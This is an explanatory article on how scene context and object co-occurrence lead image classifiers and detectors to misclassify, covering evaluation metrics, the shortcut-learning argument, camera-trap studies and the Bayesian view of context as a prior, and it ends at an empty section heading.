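# Object co-occurrence and scene context as causes of misclassification in photographs

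## What counts as context, and the errors it can cause

Object recognition is the computer vision task of naming the things in a picture. Since 2012 the leading object recognition programs have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs that people have labelled. In those photographs, objects tend to appear in the same places and with the same other objects: toasters are in kitchens, buses are on roads, and keyboards are usually in front of monitors. A network learns these patterns along with what the objects look like, and it makes errors when an object appears somewhere unusual or beside things it rarely appears with.

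An object's surroundings are usually called its context, though definitions vary. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, collects some definitions that include the time of day, the temperature and even the object's own parts. For a single photograph, it is enough to define context as everything in the image except the object that the program has to recognise. This includes the scene, the other objects, and the object's position and size relative to them. The object's pixels are the foreground, and all other pixels are the background.

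### The forms of context

In 1982 the psychologist Irving Biederman and his colleagues listed five relations between an object and its surroundings. As Jamali and colleagues summarise them, objects are more likely in some scenes than in others, have usual positions within a scene, interrupt their background, rest on surfaces, and have a familiar size relative to other objects.

Four kinds of context recur in work on photographs. The first is the scene. A sofa is likely in a living room but out of place in a jungle. The second is the other objects in the image. A blurred keyboard is hard to identify in isolation, but a monitor behind it and a mouse beside it make its identity almost certain. Researchers measure these associations by co-occurrence, which is how often two kinds of object, or an object and a kind of scene, appear in the same image. The third is position, since a car belongs on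 the road and not in the sky. The fourth is relative size. A chair normally looks smaller than the person next to it, although distance from the camera complicates the comparison.

One of these forms of context can be wrong while the others are normal. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a 3D simulator of home interiors to show the same coffee mug in its normal place, hanging in the air, in a spot where mugs seldom stand, and enlarged. A mug hovering 25 centimetres above the kitchen table is in the right room and among the right objects, but in the wrong position. A matching context is one in which an object usually appears, and a mismatched context is one in which it rarely or never appears. Many papers call these "congruent" and "incongruent".

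### What the systems output, and how researchers score it

An image classifier computes a confidence for every class on a fixed list and labels the image with the class that has the highest confidence. Its accuracy is the share of test images for which that label matches the one people assigned.

For many classifiers, both the list of classes and the photographs come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset used in the yearly contest that made ImageNet a standard test. It has 1,281,167 training photographs from Flickr and other search engines, in 1000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier that outputs "apple" would then be marked wrong for a correct answer. The contest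 therefore came to rely on top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the assigned label is missing from the classifier's five most confident classes. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong if the single most confident class is not the assigned label.

A detector finds and labels the objects in an image, and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To score the list, a program measures how well a predicted box fits a true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A box of 20 by 20 pixels around an object of 10 by 10 pixels gets 100/400, or 0.25. The usual minimum is 0.5. The program then goes through the detections from most to least confident and pairs each with the true object of the same class that it overlaps most, provided that the overlap reaches the minimum and the object isn't already paired. Any detection left unpaired counts as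 false, and any true object left unpaired counts as missed.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Suppose a set of test images contains ten dogs, and a detector reports eight, of which six are correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, because two detections are false, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6, because four dogs were missed. Accepting less confident detections would probably raise recall and lower precision.

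Average precision condenses this trade-off into one number. *Seeing without Looking* (Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar, 2019) describes the version used with COCO, the standard dataset for detectors. For one class and one minimum overlap, the scoring program takes 101 evenly spaced levels of recall from 0 to 1, finds the best precision the detector reaches at each level or a higher one, and averages the 101 values. It then averages the results across 80 classes and ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. The final score is convenient for ranking detectors but poor for diagnosing their errors, because missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes all lower it.

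Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted their dataset to contain pictures rich in context because they held that detecting things such as sunglasses, mobile phones and chairs depends heavily on it. A search for "dog" tends to return large dogs in the middle of the frame, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", and for objects together with scenes. They collected 328,000 photographs of 91 everyday kinds of object, 80 of which were in the 2014 release. An image contains 7.7 labelled objects on average, and only 10 percent of images contain a single category, against more than 60 percent in ImageNet's detection set. Pato and colleagues counted the co-occurrences in COCO and found that skis often appear with snowboards, and baseball bats with gloves and balls, while sports equipment and food rarely share a picture. Some of this presumably reflects the search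 terms as well as how often these objects appear together in the world.

A third collection, Places, has labels for settings but not for objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Places*, 2016) gathered more than 10 million photographs by searching for the names of environments combined with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny". The Places365-Standard subset has 1,803,460 training images in 365 scene categories. A network trained on it can sort other photographs by scene, which helps in checking whether an object is in its usual surroundings.

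### Three errors

An image classifier may give an object in a mismatched context a label that fits the surroundings. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2020) gives two examples from InceptionV3, ResNet50 and VGG16, three classifiers from 2014 and 2015. For a backpack in an unfamiliar setting, all three ranked "mashed potato" first, with confidences of 55, 68 and 60 percent. Most of their lower-ranked labels were also foods, including meat loaf, ice cream and cauliflower. For a chair, InceptionV3 output "guillotine" at 74.4 percent and ResNet50 "turnstile" at 53.6 percent. VGG16 ranked "forklift" first at only 9.7 percent, with "street sign" and "traffic light" just behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the mismatched context. Two pictures are too few to show how common the error is, and the chair's outline may also have contributed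 to the "guillotine" label.

A detector can also miss the object entirely. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that varies the pairing of objects and backgrounds in a controlled way, reports that detectors respond to changed context by suppressing predictions rather than making the same predictions with lower confidence. If confidence merely fell, an operator could recover the lost objects by accepting less confident detections, but no setting can recover a box that the detector never proposed. The results are consistent with detectors forming fewer candidate boxes, though the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The suppression also appears in unmodified photographs, so editing alone does not explain it.

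The reverse error is to report an absent object that the surroundings suggest. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested classifiers on backgrounds alone. When the top label was not the missing object's class, it was still among the 25 classes closest to that class in looks and meaning about a quarter of the time. Chance would give about 2.5 percent if the models were choosing among ImageNet's 1000 classes. A classifier has to output some class, so it is bound to be wrong when there is no object, and only its choice of class is informative. A detector can return an empty list, and the same mistake would count as a false detection.

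Other false detections come from using too little context. One of the detectors that Pato and colleagues examined reported a banana and an umbrella inside a clock, and a sports ball in a tree. Detectors of that generation processed the whole image to find candidate regions, but then classified each region without considering what they had found in the others. Comparing the banana detection with the rest of the picture would have given a reason to doubt it.

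### Why ordinary training absorbs context

A network learns to use the background because of how training works, without anyone instructing it to. This dependence can be traced through a single training cycle.

The training cycle starts with a photograph and a label that names the object but doesn't mark which pixels belong to it. In ImageNet the object fills 35.8 percent of the picture on average, so nearly two-thirds of the picture is something else. The network uses all the pixels together to compute a confidence for each class. A formula called the loss turns the confidence in the correct class into a penalty, typically its negative logarithm, which is close to zero when the confidence is near 1 and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. The training program then calculates which small change to each of the network's millions of internal weights would reduce the penalty,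 makes those changes, and goes on to the next photographs.

Over many cycles, training lowers the average penalty on the training set. The calculation does not distinguish between a weight that ties a hull to the label "boat" and one that ties open water to it, because both reduce the penalty as long as boats and water appear together in the photographs.

An invented example shows how much a classifier can gain from using context. Of 1000 photographs, half show buses and half show boats. In 900 of them the vehicle is in its usual surroundings, on a road or on water. In the other 100 the surroundings are swapped, with a bus on a ferry or a boat on a trailer on the motorway. In one photograph out of five, whatever the surroundings, the vehicle is too small or too well hidden to identify by its shape.

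| Rule | Correct in matching context (of 900) | Correct in mismatched context (of 100) | Correct overall (of 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, with a coin toss when unclear | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Surroundings only | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Shape when clear, surroundings otherwise | 900 | 80 | 980 |

The combined rule is by far the best of the three, and it is also the one that follows from Bayes' rule here. Compared with using shape alone, it gets ten more photographs wrong when the object and surroundings don't match, but ninety more right when they do. Training a network for average accuracy will move it towards this rule, since the ten extra errors have little effect on the average. Real networks don't follow the rule exactly, because they add up evidence from the whole image without a separate step that checks whether the object is clear. Strong evidence from the surroundings can therefore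 outweigh an object in plain view.

Bomatter and colleagues describe networks as learning statistics that link both an object's appearance and its context to its label. Measurements on real photographs are consistent with this description. When *How Far Is Too Far?* put objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points across models, which suggests that they rely mainly on the object but also use its surroundings. Context helps most when the object itself provides little information. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built to combine object and surroundings, showing the full image instead of a tight crop multiplied accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest.

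Ordinary testing does little to expose a program's dependence on context, because the test photographs usually come from the same sources as the training photographs and contain the same regularities. In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet contest added a task in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the purpose was to test whether programs had learned the appearance of the object itself "rather than its image context". A correct box shows that the program located the object, but not whether it used the object or the scene to choose the name.

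Researchers disagree about whether relying on context is a defect. Some consider it a fault because a system that can recognise a boat on the sea should also recognise one on a trailer. Others consider context a sensible prior about what is likely to be present, which any good recogniser should weigh together with the object's appearance. A third view is that the answer depends on where the system is used, and in particular on whether objects there appear with the same things as in the training photographs.

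## The view that relying on context is a fault

On this view, a classifier shouldn't rely on context because the label "boat" refers to the vessel and not the water under it, so the correct answer stays the same when someone tows the boat inland. If the classifier's answer changes when only the surroundings have changed, it has learned something other than what boats look like. A high score on ordinary test photographs doesn't rule this out, because in the example of buses and boats, the rule that used only the surroundings scored as well as the rule that used only shape.

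People who hold this view expect such rules to fail in use, because the photographs a system has to classify seldom show the same mix of objects and places as the ones it was trained on. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, give the examples of self-driving cars in new cities, security cameras in new buildings and assistive devices in new homes. They also submitted photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99 percent confidence. For a cow by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

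### The shortcut argument

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) put the argument in its most general form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Only some of the rules that a network could learn fit the training photographs. Some of these rules fit accidents of the training set and fail on new photographs from the same source, which is overfitting. The others work on such photographs, but only the intended rule continues to work when conditions change. The rules that then fail are shortcuts.

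Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training images equally well, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The images gave the network no basis for choosing shape, the rule people intended.

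A familiar example is a network that has learned to detect grass instead of cows, and fails when a cow stands on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also mention the reverse error, in which a network described a lush hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. They argue that a larger collection of photographs won't solve the problem by itself, because cows graze on grass in large collections too. The usual loss function adds to the problem, because a network trained with it tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. When detecting grass has already brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to make the network learn the shape of the cow.

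Their clearest example of failure in use comes from medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and used the rate of pneumonia there to make its predictions. The token lies outside the lungs, so it is context in the same sense as the grass around a cow.

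Geirhos and colleagues think the remedy starts with testing on data that differ systematically from the training set. A good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be difficult for most current models. The last condition is reasonable for advancing research, but it makes such tests over-represent hard cases. The tests can show that networks fail, but they are much less informative about how often networks fail in ordinary use.

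Another weakness of this view is that it depends on which solution is "intended". Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is in the eye of the beholder, although people often have clear expectations. In the star and moon example, someone who wanted to sort pictures by position would call shape the shortcut. There is wider agreement about cows, since almost everyone uses the word for the animal rather than the field it stands in.

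### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery and colleagues wanted unedited photographs in which the background could be tied to the label, so they used camera traps. Biologists leave these fixed cameras in the wild, where they take a picture when something warm or moving passes, with no photographer choosing the framing. Each camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, so a network can learn which species tend to appear in front of which bush.

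The study used 57,868 images from 20 cameras, with 15 classes of animal. The cameras were all in one region, so the species were largely the same from camera to camera. Beery and colleagues trained on images taken at ten of the cameras on even days, apart from a small share kept for validation, and tested on images taken at the same cameras on odd days. They used nine other cameras only for testing, and one more to decide when to stop training. Alternating the days kept seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife from distorting the comparison. This gave 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from the cameras used in training and 23,275 from the nine test-only cameras.

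The classifier was Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet. One version received whole images and another received only the animal, cropped along boxes that paid workers had drawn. Because the cameras take bursts of up to five pictures, Beery and colleagues also scored whole bursts, first by the most confident answer in the burst, then by counting a burst as correct if any picture in it was classified correctly. The table gives top-1 error in percent, excluding empty images.

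| Input | Scoring | Seen cameras | Unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Each picture | 19.06 | 41.04 |
| Whole image | Most confident answer in burst | 17.70 | 34.53 |
| Whole image | Any correct answer in burst | 14.92 | 28.69 |
| Cropped animal | Each picture | 8.14 | 19.56 |
| Cropped animal | Most confident answer in burst | 7.06 | 15.77 |
| Cropped animal | Any correct answer in burst | 5.52 | 12.06 |

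Error roughly doubled at unseen cameras in every row. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think it probably doesn't account for the loss. Adding more training images from the same places helped little. The classifier of cropped animals was 80.6 percent accurate at unseen cameras when trained on a quarter of the images, and 83.4 percent accurate when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a class needed 10,000 training examples to match, at unseen cameras, the error rate it had with 500 at seen ones, though the lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely.

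Detecting an animal seems to carry over to a new place much more easily than identifying it. Beery and colleagues trained two versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, and measured average precision at a minimum overlap of 0.5. On single pictures, the two versions scored 77.1 and 77.6 percent at seen cameras, and 70.2 and 71.4 percent at unseen ones. When they scored each burst of pictures by its most confident detection, the difference between seen and unseen cameras shrank to less than one point, with all four scores between 84 and 87 percent. Under the most generous scoring, all four were between 92 and 96 percent.

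Cropping is the part of the study that bears most directly on context. It cut the difference between seen and unseen cameras from 22 percentage points to 11. If the scenery outside the box had been the whole cause, the difference should have nearly vanished. However, a crop still contains some background, which may explain part of the remaining difference. It also shows the animal in more detail, so the 11-point reduction can't be attributed to background alone.

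### Camera traps since then

The basic finding has held up. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes camera traps as a reference case for what happens when conditions differ from those in training, and recommends testing a model at unseen sites before deploying it. Later experiments have also revealed more about the cause.

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, tested newer classifiers on images from the same 20 cameras. They compared whole images, crops, and crops from which a segmentation program had removed the remaining background. Each cell below gives percent accuracy at seen cameras, then at unseen ones.

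| Classifier | Whole image | Crop | Crop with background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4 / 54.4 | 89.6 / 75.2 | 87.3 / 70.8 |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9 / 53.0 | 90.1 / 75.0 | 89.2 / 75.5 |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 83.5 / 60.4 | 87.2 / 76.9 | 85.5 / 74.2 |

Cropping added 4 to 5 points at seen cameras but 16 to 22 at unseen ones. Extra detail should help in both places, so the much larger gain at unseen cameras is good evidence that the classifiers had been relying on the background. But a gap of 10 to 15 points between seen and unseen cameras remained after cropping, and removing the rest of the background barely changed it. These are validation scores, the unseen portion of which comes from a single camera, and the segmentation program struggled with small animals and infrared pictures. Even so, the results suggest that background does not explain the whole gap.

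More recent models have reduced the difference on these cameras but not eliminated it. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained and tested several models that build on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. The best, WildCLIP, reached 91.7 percent accuracy at cameras used in training and 84.5 percent at new ones, so its error nearly doubled. The others lost between 6 and 14 points.

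Santamaria and colleagues also tested three models that had not trained on pictures from any of the 20 cameras. These models also did worse on the nine cameras that the other models had not seen. CLIP's accuracy, for example, fell from 39.1 to 34.7 percent, and that of BioCLIP, a version trained on pictures of living things, fell from 21.1 to 14.5. Those nine cameras may simply produce harder pictures, which could explain part of the loss that people attribute to unfamiliar backgrounds, although drops in percentage points are hard to compare between such different levels of accuracy. The largest drop in *WildIng*, from 84.8 to 16.2 percent, is even less suitable as a measure of context, because the training images came from Africa and the test images from America, with different species.

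The scene at a fixed camera can also change enough to become unfamiliar to a model. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras as plants grew, seasons changed and animals came and went. They gave BioCLIP 2, a successor to BioCLIP, a crop around each animal and a list of the species to expect. Its accuracy exceeded 90 percent at 161 cameras but was only 50 to 80 percent at another 162. At 20 selected cameras, they then trained it further on all the pictures collected so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy dropped from 75.8 to 53.2 percent.

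Changing backgrounds are one explanation for that drop, but Jeon and colleagues found a strong alternative in the imbalance between species. On average, the two most common species made up about 71 percent of the pictures at a camera, which left very few examples of the rest. Even when the team trained on pictures from every period, so that no season was new, the resulting model did worse than the unmodified one at 214 of the 546 cameras.

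Murray, Bowland and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees*, designed their dataset to guard against shortcuts. Their classifiers look for visible signs of leprosy in footage from Guinea-Bissau. A random split would have inflated the scores, since a network could learn which camera, or which chimpanzee, goes with the disease. They therefore kept two camera locations and four individuals out of training. One of the four, Tasha, appears in the footage both before and after developing visible signs, so recognising her is not enough to classify the footage correctly.

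Across three classifiers, whole frames gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) of 0.66 to 0.76, and crops gave 0.83 to 0.87. Whole frames with sixteen times as many pixels reached only 0.69 to 0.77, so a lack of detail probably wasn't the main problem. But the crops also had the advantage of a label for one animal each, while a whole frame counted as positive if any chimpanzee in it was ill.

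### Removing one object at a time

The whole scene varies between camera-trap photographs, but Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed single objects from photographs and measured how a model's output changed. They cut out each object using the outlines that come with COCO, then filled the hole with plausible background using a second network. They did not remove objects that covered 30 percent or more of the picture.

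The classifier gave each of COCO's 80 classes a separate score. From a photograph with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, for example, Shetty and colleagues made one version without the keyboard and others that kept the keyboard but removed one of the other objects. A classifier that recognises keyboards should score "keyboard" lower in the first version than in any of the others. But in one of their examples, the score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed.

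Averaged over the classes, the version without the object outscored at least one version that contained it in 34 percent of cases. This criterion is strict because a single bad pairing is enough. Under a milder criterion, which compares the version without the object with the average of the versions that kept it, the figure was 24 percent. In most of these comparisons, the versions that kept the object were missing only one neighbouring object. The results therefore show that removing one neighbour can lower the score more than removing the object itself, which is not quite the same as showing that context alone outscores the object alone.

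Results varied widely by class. For the computer mouse, the strict figure was above 90 percent, even though the classifier's average precision on mice was 0.88, an apparently excellent score. Keyboards, sinks and tennis rackets also combined high average precision with failures in more than half of cases. These failures could not be seen in the standard score, as one would expect from the shortcut argument. However, context helps most with small objects such as mice, so a strong dependence on it is less surprising for them than it would be for a bus.

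Shetty and colleagues then studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They tested UperNet, trained on the ADE20K collection of scenes, and counted how often removing one object changed the network's accuracy on another region by more than a set amount. Removing a car had this effect on accuracy for the road in 21 percent of cases and for the sidewalk in 22 percent. In one picture, after the car was removed, the network marked a sidewalk where there was none. The road itself had not changed, so the new answer is hard to defend as a reasonable response to new evidence.

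Even people who hold this view don't count every dependence on context as a fault. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot half the time, often causing the model to label the pot a "trash can". Shetty and colleagues call this reasonable and harmless, since an empty pot does look like a trash can. Someone therefore has to judge case by case whether a changed answer is a fault.

The filled-in patches could themselves have disrupted the networks. Shetty and colleagues reply that damage from the editing should have appeared whatever they removed, but the effects were concentrated in particular pairs, such as cars and roads. They also checked unedited photographs. UperNet's overlap with the true road averaged 0.86 in 258 photographs with cars and 0.68 in 149 without. For sidewalks, the averages were 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for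 other reasons, such as narrower or unpaved roads. But when Shetty and colleagues retrained the network with some objects removed from its training pictures, its scores on photographs without cars rose to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for sidewalks, while its scores on photographs with cars hardly changed. This suggests that at least part of the difference came from a learned dependence on cars.

### Who bears the cost

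In wildlife monitoring, the documented harm is mainly to the people who sort the pictures. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on images from Parks Canada, in which the best classifier identified 95.6 percent correctly at the training locations and 68.7 percent at new ones. An organisation that relied on the first figure would have greatly overestimated the classifier's accuracy on its own cameras. Fergus also cites an evaluation of several platforms on their users' own data. The platforms missed so many animals of the species in question that most users would still have to review the output.

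Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that very few organisations had managed to put models for reviewing camera trap images into use, partly because the models didn't carry over to new cameras and regions. They used a general animal detector to crop the images, then a local classifier that received only the crops. On 4.8 million images from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game, the detector reduced the number that staff had to review by hand by about 80 percent. It also misidentified branches and rocks as animals, until the team added a step to discard detections that stayed in the same position over many frames.

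A wrong label can harm animals when it triggers an action. Fergus points out that England and Wales have different close seasons for different species of deer, and that some predator traps in New Zealand arm only when a program recognises the target species. He gives these as reasons to want accurate labels, but does not report that an animal died because a background misled a classifier.

The case on driving is weaker. Shetty and colleagues warn that confusing road and sidewalk when no car is present could be catastrophic for a self-driving car. Their evidence consists of errors on still photographs by a network that was not controlling a car, and they describe no accident.

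### Context, or something else that changed

Proponents of this view still have to show that the surroundings cause these errors, because a new camera-trap site differs from the old one in more than its scenery. Beery and colleagues count lighting as part of a new environment, and they list weather, camera type, camera orientation and species frequency among the things that vary between locations. Some of their cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, so the same bobcat can look quite different at two sites even in a tight crop. Such differences may explain why so much of the loss remains after cropping and background removal.

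Isolating the effect of context would require photographs of the same animal, taken with the same camera in the same light, against different surroundings. Such photographs are rare, so researchers usually make them by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. They measure the background gap, which is how much more accurate a model is on backgrounds from the object's own class than on random ones. Pasting keeps the animal and camera the same, but it introduces hard edges, mismatched light and wrong scale, any of which might change the output on its own. Removing objects carries a similar risk, which Shetty and colleagues' unedited photographs reduce only for roads and sidewalks. To attribute an error to context with confidence, one would want to see it both in edited pictures that control for traces of editing and in unedited photographs matched for camera and light.

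## The view that context is a sensible prior

Defenders of context usually argue from poor-quality photographs. In a sharp close-up, an object's colour, shape and texture are enough to identify it, and Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, accept that recognition could then, in principle, do without the surroundings. But many objects in photographs are small, blurred, badly lit or half hidden. Their pixels fit several classes, and the only other evidence is the rest of the picture. A classifier that ignores it will make avoidable errors.

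Torralba and Sinha describe two blurred street scenes. People see a car in one and a pedestrian in the other, although the pedestrian is the same shape as the car, turned by 90 degrees. When the picture is sharp, they recognise the rotated car. Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2010), in *Using the Forest to See the Trees*, show a black blob that looks like a plate, a bottle, a mobile phone, a car, a pedestrian or a shoe, depending on the scene around it. These are demonstrations rather than measurements, but Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that in low-resolution images people recognise objects about as accurately from context alone as from appearance alone.

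The argument also depends on objects appearing in regular surroundings, since surroundings that varied at random would be no evidence of what an object is. Torralba and Sinha averaged about 300 photographs of people, shifted so that the head was always in the centre. Some structure remained in the background, and it differed with the size of the head, whereas random backgrounds would have averaged to an even grey. Some objects have more regular surroundings than others. Oliva and Torralba (2007) note that a plate is usually on a table but may be on a shelf or a wall, whereas a fire hydrant is always on the sidewalk. They expect recognition to be more accurate for objects like the hydrant, which have a strong relationship with their surroundings.

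More recently, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, objected to the habit of dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations", associations judged unfit to rely on. They argue that this ignores how much the background contributes. A spectacled bear, for example, is easier to recognise among plants because it is the most herbivorous of all bears. Context can also mislead. In their example, a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa could pass for a snow leopard.

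Janouskova and colleagues cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who trained separate classifiers on the objects and the backgrounds from part of ImageNet. The background classifier was right on nearly 75 percent of the images that the object classifier got wrong. If the two classifiers fail on different pictures, combining object and background evidence could improve accuracy a lot. However, a picture with its object blanked out still shows where the object was and roughly how big it was, so some of the background classifier's accuracy may come from those cues rather than from the scenery.

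### Bayes' rule for an object in a scene

Torralba and Sinha use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to determine how much weight the surroundings deserve. Let O stand for the presence of a certain kind of object, L for the local appearance (measurements from the region where the object might be) and C for the context (measurements from the rest of the image). The vertical bar means "given".

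P(O | L, C) = P(L | O, C) × P(O | C) / P(L | C)

- P(O | L, C) is the probability that the object is there, given both its appearance and its surroundings. This is what the classifier needs to know.
- P(O | C) is the prior, the probability of the object judged from the surroundings alone. For a car, it is high in a street and very low in a living room.
- P(L | O, C) is the likelihood, the probability of this appearance if the object really is there, in these surroundings.
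- P(L | C) is the probability of this appearance in these surroundings, whatever object produced it.

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when two candidates are compared. The odds between them equal the ratio of their likelihoods multiplied by the ratio of their priors.

Torralba and Sinha let O include the object's position and size as well as its class. They split the prior into three factors: which objects are likely to be in the scene, where each is likely to be, and how large it is likely to look there.

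Torralba and colleagues write that most detectors of the time used only the object's own region. This amounts to assuming that P(O | L, C) equals P(O | L), and it treats the background only as a source of false alarms. They calculate that if the detector for each class raises one false alarm in every ten images, a system with 1000 classes will raise 100 per image. A context prior can remove many of these, such as cars in living rooms, and Torralba and others later built detectors that used one.

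### A drill in a bathroom

An invented example shows how the rule combines the two kinds of evidence. A photograph of a bathroom contains a blurred object with a handle and a barrel. A drill would produce these pixels twice as often as a hair dryer would, but bathrooms contain 50 hair dryers for every drill. The odds that the object is a hair dryer are therefore 50 to 2, or 25 to 1, which is a probability of about 96 percent.

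Now suppose the photograph is sharp enough to show the drill bit, and appearance favours the drill by 1000 to 1. The bathroom still favours the hair dryer by 50 to 1, so the combined odds are 20 to 1 for the drill, a probability of 95 percent. The visual evidence now outweighs the same prior that decided the first case, so the prior doesn't need to be adjusted.

Finally, suppose that the classifier counts the scene twice by treating the tiles and the washbasin as independent evidence, although both only indicate that the room is a bathroom. The scene then favours the hair dryer by 50 × 50, or 2500 to 1, and the classifier favours the hair dryer overall by 2.5 to 1 even though the drill is clearly visible.

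| Case | Appearance favours the drill by | Scene favours the hair dryer by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred object | 2 to 1 | 50 to 1 | Hair dryer, 25 to 1 (96%) |
| Clear object | 1000 to 1 | 50 to 1 | Drill, 20 to 1 (95%) |
| Clear object, scene counted twice | 1000 to 1 | 2500 to 1 | Hair dryer, 2.5 to 1 (71%) |

Even the correct rule makes mistakes, as it did with some of the buses and boats. It would score zero on a test containing only blurred drills in bathrooms, although no other rule with the same evidence would do better on bathroom photographs as a whole. A low score on objects in mismatched contexts therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is using context badly.

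### Using context and overweighting it

If a classifier gives context the right weight, the surroundings change its answer only when the object is unclear, so most of the errors they cause should involve unclear objects. A classifier that mislabels an object in plain view because of the scene has probably given the scene too much weight, which is a reason to correct the weight but not to stop using context.

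Supporters of context can therefore agree with its critics about some of the failures, such as when a network mistakenly marked a sidewalk after Shetty and colleagues removed a car from a photograph. The two sides disagree about the remedy and about errors on objects that are hard to make out.

It is not always obvious whether an error comes from weak recognition of the object or too much weight on the scene, because an object that is clear to a person may be unclear to a network. A network that can't distinguish two species by their coats is right to consider the habitat, even in a sharp photograph, and its error would come from weak recognition. One test is to give the same model a crop of the object alone. If it is confident and correct about the crop but wrong about the whole photograph, too much weight on the scene is a plausible explanation.

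Janouskova and colleagues give examples of context both misleading and helping CLIP. The model correctly labelled a tight crop of one photograph "apple" with 99 percent confidence, but labelled the whole photograph "tennis ball" with 89 percent. It wrongly labelled a crop of another photograph "plug" with 46 percent confidence, but correctly labelled the whole photograph "car" with 80 percent. They chose these photographs, and some of the wrong labels available to CLIP, to illustrate the point.

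### What removing context costs

If context is useful evidence, removing it should lower accuracy in typical surroundings and raise accuracy in misleading ones. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared whole photographs with crops made by an object-finding program. They tested ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model trained on images together with text. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the whole photograph, then on the crop.

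| Test photographs | ConvNeXt | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4 / 82.2 | 82.1 / 77.2 |
| Hard ImageNet: classes closely tied to a background | 81.3 / 76.4 | 74.4 / 57.3 |
| CounterAnimal: animals in common surroundings | 87.3 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| CounterAnimal: animals in rare surroundings | 71.6 / 77.6 | 82.4 / 83.0 |
| ObjectNet: unusual backgrounds and viewpoints | 25.7 / 39.3 | 60.7 / 59.4 |

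The results only partly fit the prediction. With crops, SigLIP2 lost 5 points on ordinary photographs and 17 on the classes most closely tied to a background. ConvNeXt lost almost nothing on ordinary photographs, so the area outside the crop helped it little on average. It did slightly better with crops even for animals in common surroundings. The losses on Hard ImageNet probably overstate the value of context, because Janouskova and colleagues attribute them to badly placed crops.

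The gains in unusual surroundings are also hard to interpret. A centre crop, which trims the edges of a picture regardless of where the object is, accounted for 11.8 of the 13.6 points ConvNeXt gained on ObjectNet and 5.1 of the 6.0 it gained on animals in rare surroundings. As with the camera-trap crops, some of the gain may come from showing the object in more detail.

The case for context is stronger with fungi. BioCLIP's accuracy at naming species of fungi fell from 18.6 percent on whole photographs to 13.6 percent on crops. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that many species depend on conditions visible in the background, and that related specimens often appear together. They add that the fungi were harder to locate automatically than other objects, which may explain some of the drop. They propose combining the predictions from the crop and the whole picture, so that a model can use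 context when it is informative and ignore it otherwise.

### A prior from the wrong place

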